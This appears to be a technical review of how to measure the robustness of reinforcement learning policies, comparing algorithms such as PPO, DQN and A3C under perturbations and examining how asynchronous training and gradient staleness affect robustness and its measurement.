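| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 32.6 | 259.1 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 6.6 | 44.4 | 19.9 | 44.4 |

The loss stayed within the tolerance in 77 per cent of the 48 combinations of three robots, four algorithms and four tolerances, and within 1.25 times the tolerance in 85 per cent. The method was least reliable at the highest tolerance, where the loss exceeded the tolerance in five of the 12 combinations and was more than three times as large as intended in two.

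Staying within the tolerance is also an easy test to pass, because a very small budget would do it. For comparing algorithms, it matters more whether the same $\beta$ causes similar losses across them. On HalfCheetah, losses were much more similar at the same $\beta$ than at a fixed budget. The largest was twice the smallest at $\beta = 40$, and 34 times the smallest at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. On Walker2d, however, losses varied more at $\beta = 40$, where they ranged from 12 to 128, than at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where they ranged from 129 to 205.

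Discounting also hides much of the damage. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 500 steps into an episode has less than 1 per cent of its full weight, so a late fall barely lowers the discounted return. On Hopper with $\beta = 40$, one attack cut the undiscounted return by 28 per cent for PPO and 63 per cent for SA-PPO, although both discounted losses were within the tolerance.

The method adjusts each policy's budget to produce a chosen loss, so the policies can be ranked by the size of the errors they tolerate but not by loss. On Hopper, SA-PPO tolerated larger errors than the other policies in nearly every reading. But an engineer who already knows how inaccurate a robot's sensors are should test every policy with those errors, since they will be the same whichever policy the robot uses.

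The method does not yet provide a way to compare DQN with PPO. All the tested policies belong to the PPO family, with four training runs for each algorithm and robot. The calculation needs action probabilities that change smoothly with the observation, which a DQN lacks. Chen, Liu and Katz also set the strength of the penalty separately for each algorithm and robot, from 0.0075 to 0.25. That choice matters a great deal, since removing the penalty raised PPO's loss on HalfCheetah at $\beta = 20$ from 17 to 285.

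### Rankings under disturbance

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) compares a wider range of algorithms. It tests PPO, DDPG, TD3 and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it, along with LQI, a classical controller calculated from the system's equations. All five had the same objective. The tasks included moving two masses joined by a spring and steering an underwater vehicle, first in normal conditions and then with a sudden disturbance and sensor noise.

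Agyei and colleagues describe a "dramatic shift in performance rankings under uncertainty" for the two masses. Their figures support this for some measures but not for the main measure of accuracy. The table shows Kendall correlations, calculated from the published results, between the rankings of the five controllers under normal and disturbed conditions. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same.

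| Task | Squared tracking error | Time-weighted error | Control effort | Smoothness of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two masses and a spring | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Underwater vehicle | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Noise and disturbance changed how much effort the controllers used and how smoothly they operated, but not which ones tracked the target most accurately. TD-MPC2 used the least effort to steer the vehicle in normal conditions and the most under disturbance. A tester who measured only accuracy would have missed this change, which matters for battery life and wear.

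A harsher test of the vehicle changed the accuracy ranking. It combined a larger turn with limits on the rudder, dynamics missing from the model, noise and a disturbance. LQI became unstable. TD-MPC2, the least accurate of the four learned controllers in normal conditions, became marginally the most accurate, with a squared error of 3.73 compared with 3.74 for TD3. The ranking also changed when the controllers moved from simulation to a small real drone, where PPO rose from last to third. Agyei and colleagues give one figure per controller, without intervals, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

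### Training for the test

A score is also harder to interpret when a policy has trained against the same kind of perturbation as the test uses. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared ordinary Double DQN, a variant of DQN, with two versions trained to resist small changes to each pixel, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. The test used changes that need no knowledge of the policy, such as altered brightness, rotation, blur and image compression. The measure was

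$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{perturbed score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{minimum score}}$$

so 0 means no damage and 1 means total collapse.

When Korkmaz varied the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression, the ordinary policies were more robust than the adversarially trained ones over a wide range. One range of brightness changes made the adversarially trained policy collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, while a change in brightness affects the whole image, so training against adversarial perturbations can leave a policy more vulnerable to brightness changes.

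Ordinary training did not always have the advantage. In the game BankHeist, blur had an impact of 0.003 on SA-DDQN and 0.983 on the ordinary policy. Most of the other changes in that comparison had an impact close to 1 on all three policies, so they were too strong to show which policy was most robust.

Adversarially trained policies can also be vulnerable to small perturbations computed from another policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) computed a perturbation from one frame of an ordinary policy's game and added it to every frame that an SA-DDQN policy received. The impact was 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong, while random noise of the same size had an impact of at most 0.06. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because the 2021 paper took the minimum score from a player that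 always chooses the worst action.

The effect of robust training can also be confused with that of the underlying algorithm. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* notes that researchers had demonstrated some robust training methods for PPO and A2C but not for algorithms that learn from stored experience. If a robust PPO policy beats an ordinary SAC policy, the advantage may come from the robust training rather than from PPO. RobustRLlib therefore includes an ordinary baseline for each kind of algorithm; Chen and colleagues use PPO and SAC.

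### Variation between training runs

Because robustness varies between random seeds, even several training runs per algorithm may be too few to show which algorithm is more robust. For example, suppose a tester trains five DQN and five PPO policies and measures their retention ratios under sensor noise:

| Algorithm | Five training runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.60 |
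| PPO | 0.58, 0.66, 0.72, 0.74, 0.80 | 0.70 |

PPO's mean is higher by 0.10, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about −0.02 to 0.22, so the algorithms may be equally robust. With 20 training runs per algorithm and the same means and spread, the interval would be about 0.05 to 0.15. Running more episodes with the same ten policies would not narrow the interval this much.

The tester should report the interval for the difference between algorithms, the number of training runs and, if possible, every run's result. Unlike the interval, a standard deviation describes how much individual policies vary and does not shrink as the number of runs grows. Resampling the runs is a common way to calculate the interval, but it tends to make the interval too narrow when there are only three to five runs.

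Robustness results also depend on which network is tested from each run. *REFINEPPO* (2026) follows the common procedure of taking the checkpoint with the highest return from each run, testing it again over ten episodes, and reporting the mean and standard deviation across runs. This is reasonable for measuring nominal performance, but it adds some luck to robustness measurements because a policy's weak points can move between checkpoints, as Corsi and colleagues found. It is safer to test the final network from every run, or to fix the selection method in advance and use it for every algorithm.

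### Testing whether equal scores mean equal robustness

A validity test should compare a measure's ranking of policies with an independent result, first within each algorithm and then across algorithms. Agyei and colleagues' controllers for the two masses show why both comparisons are necessary. The paper gives each controller's gain margin (how much the strength of its response can increase before it becomes unstable) and delay margin (how much delay it can tolerate). The two margins rank the four learned controllers in the same order, for a Kendall correlation of 1. Adding LQI, which has the largest gain margin and the smallest delay margin, lowers the correlation to 0.2.

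The choice of policies also affects correlations within a family. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the returns of ordinary PPO and four robust methods under two attacks. The rankings under the two attacks have a correlation of 1 on HalfCheetah and 0.6 on Hopper. Much of the agreement on Hopper comes from ordinary PPO, which has much lower returns than the robust methods under both attacks. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.33.

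Five policies are also too few for a reliable correlation. If two measures are unrelated, the Kendall correlation between them has a standard deviation of about 0.41 with five policies and 0.16 with 20. A sound test of a measure for DQN and PPO could work as follows:

1. Train at least 20 policies with each algorithm, using the same hidden layers and similar amounts of tuning.
2. Check that the two groups have similar nominal performance, and set aside policies that have not learned the task.
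3. Calculate the measure for every policy.
4. Run every policy under perturbations that played no part in the measure or in training and that don't depend on the network's outputs, such as recorded sensor errors or extra friction.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the measure and the retention ratio in step 4, separately for DQN and PPO and then for all the policies together.

If the correlations are high within each algorithm but low overall, the measure can rank policies trained by the same algorithm, but it can't reliably compare a DQN policy with a PPO policy. If the correlations are low within each algorithm but high overall, the measure mostly reflects which algorithm trained the policy. Neuron coverage could show this second pattern if DQN's large action values activated more neurons and DQN policies were also less robust.

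A high overall correlation still doesn't prove that equal scores mean equal robustness. The tester can check this directly by fitting

$$\text{retention ratio} = a + b \times \text{score} + c \times \text{PPO}$$

where PPO is 1 for a PPO policy and 0 for a DQN policy. The number $c$ is then the average difference in retention between PPO and DQN policies with the same score. If its interval is narrow and close to 0, a given score means about the same for both algorithms under those perturbations. If the interval is wide, the test needs more policies.

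## How asynchronous training affects robustness and its measurement

The outcome of an A3C run depends partly on how fast each processor works. Two runs with the same code, settings and random seed can apply their updates in different orders and finish with different networks. Asynchronous training might therefore change how robust policies are and make robustness scores harder to interpret. There is very little direct evidence on either question.

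### How A3C and A2C update a network

In A3C, several workers run at the same time, each in its own copy of the environment. Every worker repeats the same cycle:

1. Copy the current weights of the shared network.
2. Act with this copy for a fixed number of steps, or until the episode ends.
3. Calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight so that actions with better results than the critic expected become more probable.
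4. Apply the gradient to the shared weights without waiting for the other workers.

Mnih and colleagues ran the workers on the cores of a single machine and used no locks, so two workers could write to the shared weights at the same time.

In A2C, all the workers start from the same weights, and the faster ones sit idle until the slowest has finished. The program then combines their gradients into one update, and every worker copies the new weights. A3C avoids this wait, and with 16 workers it reached a reference score on seven Atari games 12.5 times as fast as with one.

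Parallel workers usually visit different parts of the environment, so their combined data are more varied than consecutive steps from a single worker. Mnih and colleagues credit this variety with stabilising training, and it lets A3C do without DQN's memory of past steps. A2C also runs its workers in parallel, so if varied data make a policy more robust, A2C should benefit too, and only the effects of updating without waiting for other workers are specific to A3C.

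Mnih and colleagues also describe A3C as "robust", meaning that training succeeds under many settings. They trained it on five games with 50 different learning rates and sets of starting weights, and a wide range of learning rates gave good scores on each game. They did not perturb the trained policies in this experiment.

### Gradients that arrive late

Suppose 16 workers are learning CartPole, and one of them copies the shared weights after update 100. While it acts, the other 15 workers each apply an update. The worker then computes its gradient from the weights at update 100 but applies it to the weights at update 115, so the gradient's staleness is 15.

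For example, suppose the task is to minimise $\frac{1}{2}x^2$, starting from $x = 1$ with a step size of 0.5. The gradient at any point is $x$, and each update subtracts half the gradient from the current value.

| Update | $x$ without delay | $x$ with gradients one update old |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | −0.125 |

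With the delay, the second update still uses the gradient from $x = 1$, so it subtracts another 0.5 and reaches the minimum. The third update uses the gradient from $x = 0.5$ and overshoots. The delayed version still converges, but more slowly.

A delay is more likely to prevent convergence when the step size is larger. With a step size of 1.5, training without a delay still converges, going from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25. With a delay of one update, it goes from 1 to −0.5, −2, −1.25 and 1.75, and the swings keep growing. To converge on this task, the step size must be below 2 without a delay, below 1 with a delay of one update, and below about 0.1 with a delay of 15. A learning rate that works with a few workers may therefore fail with many.

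*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports a similar relationship in the training of large language models with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question instead of using a critic. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/S$, where $S$ is the interval at which the data-generating policy is synchronised with the policy being trained.

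### What the convergence proof covers

Late gradients do not stop A3C from converging if the delays are limited and the steps are small enough. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic*, proved this for a version of the algorithm. Leaving out a regularisation term, the actor's update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\, v(x_k,\, \theta_{k-\tau_k},\, \omega_{k-\tau_k})$$

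where $\theta$ is the actor's weights, $\omega$ is the critic's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $v$ is the gradient estimated from the sample $x_k$. The staleness of update $k$ is $\tau_k$, so the worker calculates the gradient with weights from $\tau_k$ updates earlier.

The proof assumes a maximum delay $K_0$, with $\tau_k \leq K_0$ for every update. If the samples are independent, the average squared size of the true gradient after $K$ updates is at most of the order

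$$\frac{1}{K^{2/5}} + \frac{K_0}{K^{3/5}} + \frac{K_0^2}{K^{4/5}} + \varepsilon_{app}$$

The two terms containing $K_0$ come from staleness. For a fixed $K_0$, they shrink faster than $1/K^{2/5}$, so the effect of staleness becomes negligible in a long enough run. The last term is the critic's approximation error, which more training does not remove.

The maximum delay usually grows in proportion to the number of workers, and the proof holds only if the delay grows no faster than $K^{1/5}$, where $K$ is the number of updates. Doubling the number of workers therefore requires 32 times as many updates to keep the same form of guarantee. Within that limit, each of $N$ workers needs about $1/N$ of the samples that one worker would need alone.

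Real workers don't collect independent samples, because each state in an episode depends on the one before. For this case, Shen and colleagues proved a weaker result, in which convergence slows as the maximum delay grows. They could not prove that training time falls in proportion to the number of workers, and their tests on CartPole and Atari games also showed a smaller speed-up in some cases.

The proof also differs from the original A3C by assuming a linear critic, whereas Mnih and colleagues used a neural network, and by letting only one worker write to the shared weights at a time. If a worker stalls for an hour and then submits a gradient thousands of updates old, the proof holds only if the system discards that gradient.

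A convergence proof for A3C would not establish whether its policies are robust, because it concerns how well training optimises the nominal task. For example, two CartPole policies can both have a gradient near zero and a return of 500, yet respond differently to an angle reading that is wrong by two degrees. The proof also would not imply that A3C and A2C reach the same policy.

### A robustness measure designed for A3C

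Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Assessment of Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic*, studied robustness and parallel training together. They were concerned that A3C policies do not cope well with even slight random disturbances, and that researchers had largely ignored how faster training affects this. Their measure has four steps:

1. Calculate the deviations in the policy's action probabilities in each state.
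2. Put the deviations for all the states into one matrix.
3. Calculate the skewness and sparseness of the matrix.
4. Combine the two in a weighted sum, which is the overall robustness score.

A dynamic version of the measure samples states from the whole state space as the training episodes change. The published abstracts, in English and Chinese, describe the method but don't give the formulas, specify the reference from which the probabilities deviate, or name the baseline used to check the results.

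The usual statistical definitions give some idea of what the measures could capture. For $n$ deviations $d_1, \dots, d_n$ with mean $\bar{d}$, they are

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^3}{\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2\right]^{3/2}}, \qquad \text{sparseness} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i |d_i| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Suppose there are ten states. Policy A has a deviation of 0.5 in one state and 0 in the rest. Policy B has a deviation of 0.04 in five states and 0.06 in the other five.

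| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Largest deviation | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Skewness | 2.67 | 0 |
| Sparseness | 1 | 0.03 |

Both measures are high when the deviations are concentrated in a few states. Chen and colleagues interpret higher values as greater robustness, which would favour policy A because it is completely steady in nine states out of ten. But a shift of 0.06 will rarely change which action is most probable, while a shift of 0.5 often will. An adversary could also wait for policy A's one weak state. With these definitions, doubling every deviation leaves both scores unchanged, so they reflect how the deviations are distributed, not their size. Whether the 2021 measures share these problems depends on their exact formulas.

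Chen and colleagues tested their method on a pathfinding task with different numbers of workers and different learning rates. The assessment was 83.3 per cent accurate against the baseline. The abstracts do not give the number of cases, so the precision of this figure is unclear. The 95 per cent interval would run from about 36 to nearly 100 per cent for five correct out of six, but from about 65 to 94 per cent for 25 out of 30.

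*Robustness Assessment of Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic* reports that skewness fell by up to 38.1 per cent and sparseness by up to 7.86 per cent as the number of workers increased. Lower learning rates usually raised both. The paper interprets these results to mean that policies became less robust with more workers and more robust with lower learning rates. How much the overall score changes depends on how the two metrics are weighted. If both of the largest falls came from the same comparison, the weighted sum could fall by anything from 7.86 to 38.1 per cent.

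Both results are consistent with staleness reducing robustness. More workers make gradients older, while a lower learning rate means the shared weights move less before an old gradient arrives. But a lower learning rate can also leave a policy less thoroughly trained, which could change its action probabilities even without staleness, and changing the number of workers can change the mix of states the policy learns from. A synchronous version with the same numbers of workers would help separate these explanations.

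### Fragile policies without a synchronous control

*Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes A3C as effective for tasks such as Atari games and robot control and stresses that robustness and stability are critical in reinforcement learning. Two pathfinding studies show that A3C policies can fail under small changes.

In *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2018) attacked a simulated robot by adding walls to its map. The robot could detect only its immediate surroundings, such as which directions were open. The attack found the route along which the critic's value rose fastest, then placed a short wall across the area around that route, while still leaving a way to the target.

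The researchers counted an attack as successful if the robot never reached the target or took much longer than normal. They used 1,000 random maps at each of ten sizes, from 10 × 10 to 100 × 100. Between 91.91 and 96.59 per cent of the generated walls succeeded, depending on map size. In 16 detailed examples, the robot never arrived in 12, took 85 to 109 seconds in three, and took 8 seconds in one.

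The study's score for the severity of an attack is less convincing than its success rate. A robot that arrived after 109 seconds scored 19.75, while one that stopped about four squares from the target and never arrived scored 8.18, even though Chen and colleagues had intended failure to arrive to count as more serious than delay.

*Adversarial retraining attack of asynchronous advantage actor‐critic based pathfinding* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the attack, which had a success rate of 95 per cent using a single wall that was 2.95 units long on average. The harm was lost time, because the attack triggered a long period of retraining that continued until the robot found its way.

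These attacks show that the A3C policies were fragile, but not that asynchrony was the cause. In the 2018 study, the robot trained on one unmodified map and then had to cross an altered version of it. After being retrained with just one altered map, it resisted, on average, at least 93.89 per cent of the other attacks that had succeeded before. The retrained robot still used A3C, so the narrow training data probably explain much of the original weakness. The study also reports that a Q-learning robot got past the added walls, but Q-learning differs from A3C in many ways besides asynchrony.

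Network design can also affect the robustness of asynchronously trained policies. *Learning to Factor Policies and Action-Value Functions* (2017) compared A3C with FARA3C, a version that splits each action into components and learns about them separately. The test sometimes replaced the policy's chosen action with a random pick from its two highest-ranked actions. As the probability of replacement rose from 0 to 0.5, FARA3C lost a smaller share of its best score than A3C did. Both versions trained asynchronously, so asynchrony alone cannot explain the difference.

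### A3C and PPO under the same attack

Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct comparison in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*. They trained A3C and PPO policies with the same network design to command troops in two StarCraft II scenarios, one of attack and one of defence. After training, they used FGSM attacks to alter the map image and other game data that the policies received, and measured the retention ratio over 100 episodes at each perturbation budget.

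In both scenarios, A3C kept slightly more of its reward than PPO under small perturbations and less under large ones. Dabholkar and colleagues do not firmly conclude which algorithm is more robust. The retention ratio also suits this task poorly, because it depends on where zero falls on the reward scale and the game subtracts points for lost units.

In the attack scenario, the adversary had surprisingly little effect on A3C. But the A3C policy also earned much less reward than PPO without any perturbation, despite training for about 100 million steps to PPO's 40 million. To test whether the algorithm or the policy's poor performance explained the result, the researchers trained another PPO policy for only a million steps, until its reward was similar to A3C's.

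The partly trained PPO policy responded to the attack much as the A3C policy did. Over five episodes, the perturbations barely changed how often the A3C policy chose each action, and only slightly changed how often the partly trained PPO policy chose each one. The researchers also tested 10,000 random perturbations around one observation. The outputs of both weak policies usually stayed close to their original choice, while the fully trained PPO policy was more sensitive.

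A weak policy can look robust because it makes little use of its observations, as with a CartPole policy that always pushes left. If asynchronous training slows learning, a policy evaluated after a fixed number of training steps could appear robust only because it is undertrained. Any comparison of A3C and A2C needs to match the policies' nominal performance, or at least measure how robustness changes with it.

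Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm had little effect on the attack, but their evidence comes from one partly trained PPO policy in one scenario. PPO also differs from A3C in how it limits and repeats updates, so even a clear difference in their results would not isolate the effect of asynchrony.

Other studies also did not compare asynchronous and synchronous versions of the same algorithm. In 2017, Huang and colleagues attacked Atari policies trained with A3C and other algorithms, but they did not include a synchronous version of A3C. Behzadan and Hsu found that A2C had the lowest regret with a budget of five perturbations, but they did not test A3C.

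### When timing changes the result

Experiments on learning speed show more clearly what effects asynchrony can have. *Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) studied IMPALA, a system in which many actors collect experience while a separate learner updates the network. An actor can receive new weights in the middle of a trajectory, so steps of the same trajectory may come from different policies.

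Two versions of IMPALA with identical hyperparameters, each run with ten random seeds, produced noticeably different return curves and critic errors. In one version, the learner paused for a second after each update, so the actors changed policy about once in every 240 steps instead of 12 or 13 times.

This result came from one environment, with settings the researchers chose to magnify the effect. In their main tests on 57 Atari games, the same implementation of IMPALA gave consistent results on two hardware set-ups. Timing can therefore change training even when every setting is the same, but the difference isn't always visible.

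*Cleanba* makes the delay predictable by always training the learner on data from the second most recent policy while the actors collect the next batch. Compared with fully synchronous training, this made PPO less data-efficient but caused no discernible loss for IMPALA. Huang, Weng and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO made 16 gradient updates per batch and IMPALA made only four, so PPO's data came from a more outdated policy.

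Algorithms can also respond differently to the same delay. In *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026), each actor used a policy chosen at random from the learner's last $D+1$ saved policies. With $D = 30$, the paper's new method reached an error near zero, while standard policy gradients and PPO levelled off at errors about ten times higher. The new method did better with $D = 100$ than the others did with $D = 1$. It evaluates past actions using their probabilities under the current policy, which makes old data less harmful. A finding about A3C may therefore not apply to other asynchronous algorithms.

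Staleness has become a major practical issue in reinforcement learning for language models. A model may take a long time to write an answer, so synchronous training would leave many processors idle. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates updates made while the model writes an answer from those made while the finished answer waits for the trainer. If three updates occur during writing and two during waiting, the answer is five updates old. In controlled tests that discarded answers older than a set limit, raising that limit slowed early learning.

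*Stale but Stable* (2026) found that PPO updates became more brittle as staleness grew under a fixed clipping band, which treats all data as equally reliable. It proposes narrowing one side of the band for stale data. For example, if training on an old sample would make a word more probable, the upper limit on the probability ratio might fall from 1.2 to 1.1, so the update stops sooner.

Papers define "staleness" in different ways. *Highly Parallelized Reinforcement Learning Training with Relaxed Assignment Dependencies* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the size of a training batch divided by the size of the store from which it comes. By this definition, a batch of 100 trajectories from a store of 10,000 has a staleness of 0.01, which is not comparable with a delay of 15 updates. The paper's system controls this ratio while letting data collection and training run independently,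 and it converged up to 4.37 times as fast as the baseline systems.

These studies deal with learning speed, stability and task scores. A system can solve its staleness problem by these measures and still produce a policy that fails when a sensor drifts.

### Whether asynchrony undermines the measures

Robustness scores for asynchronously trained policies raise three concerns. The table separates what the evidence or the algorithm's design shows from what is only inferred.

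| Concern | Shown | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Results depend on worker count and timing | Both can change learning, and skewness and sparseness changed with the number of workers | A retention ratio or adversarial regret from one run may not hold for the next |
| Activation ranges come from several networks | Workers can hold different weights at the same moment | Ranges recorded during training may distort coverage scores |
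| Training has no single stream of data | Each worker generates its own data, and A3C has no replay memory | Testers may be unable to rebuild the data that a measure uses as its reference |

The inference about worker count and timing is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. Robustness varies between random seeds even in synchronous training. Suppose the retention ratio has a standard deviation of 0.09 between seeds, and timing adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.03. The total standard deviation would be about 0.095, so timing would hardly matter. A tester could measure the effect of timing by running A3C 20 times with the same seed on the same machine, then comparing the spread in retention ratios with that of 20 runs with different seeds.

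Measures such as k-multisection coverage depend on each neuron's activation range. A neuron's output might reach 10 in one worker's old copy of the network but never exceed 6 in the finished one. If the tester records a range of 0 to 10 during training, the finished network can reach at most 60 per cent of that neuron's sections, and an unusual output of 8 would count as normal. DQN and PPO have a milder version of this problem, but with A3C the tester has to keep track of several sets of weights at once.

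The lack of a single data stream also affects measures based on states. Mnih and colleagues designed A3C to learn from experience as it arrives, so the workers don't need to save it. A developer can still record every state from a run, along with the worker and the version of the weights that produced it, but another run might produce a different set of states.

The main reply to all three concerns is that testers can freeze the network once training stops. The policy is then a fixed set of weights, so its retention ratio, adversarial regret and formal guarantees depend on those weights, the environment and the perturbations, not on the order in which workers made their updates. Testers can also remeasure activation ranges by running the frozen network on a fixed list of states.

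This reply is convincing for a claim about one particular network. But the developer needs to stop all the workers before saving it, because with lock-free updates, a file saved during training could mix weights from before and after an update. The tester should then use this saved network, not a worker's older copy.

A robustness score measured on a frozen network applies only to that network, not to A3C in general or to the next network a company trains. A developer who retrains a policy on a faster machine therefore cannot assume that the old score still holds. The same is true after synchronous retraining with a new seed, but asynchronous training can produce a different network even with the same seed.

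### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trains the same policy with and without asynchrony and compares its robustness scores, and a published experiment that does so is hard to find. Comparing A3C with A2C would be a good start, but the two differ in more than staleness. With 16 workers that each act for five steps, A2C makes one update from all 80 steps of data, while A3C makes 16 updates from five steps each, so a difference in robustness could come from batch size.

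Two extra versions would separate these effects. In the first, the workers take turns, so each copies the weights, acts and applies its gradient before the next begins. This would be slow, but every gradient would be up to date. In the second, the workers still take turns, but the program delays each gradient by exactly 15 updates.

| Training method | Data in each update | Staleness |
|---|---|---|
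| A2C | All 16 workers | 0 |
| Taking turns | One worker | 0 |
| Taking turns with a fixed delay | One worker | 15 |
| A3C | One worker | Depends on timing |

Comparing A2C with taking turns would show the effect of batch size. Adding the fixed delay would show the effect of staleness, and comparing the fixed delay with A3C would show whether irregular timing also matters. All four methods should use the same network, optimiser and number of environment steps. Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each method, because a delay can make an otherwise good learning rate unstable. They should also report results at one shared rate.

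With 20 random seeds per method, the experiment would produce 80 policies. The researchers would match them by nominal performance and measure their retention ratios under the same perturbations. They would also train new adversaries against each policy and calculate neuron coverage and the 2021 skewness and sparseness measures on the same list of states.

If policies with similar nominal performance had different retention ratios, this would show that the training method affects robustness. To check the measures, the researchers would test whether each score predicts retention under new perturbations equally well for all four methods. For example, if skewness predicted retention for A2C but not for A3C, it would be a poor measure for A3C, the algorithm it was designed to assess.

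The experiment could begin with CartPole, since a single computer could train all 80 policies. But CartPole's episodes are short and its network is small, so the experiment would need to be repeated on a harder task, with the range of delays found in large training systems.
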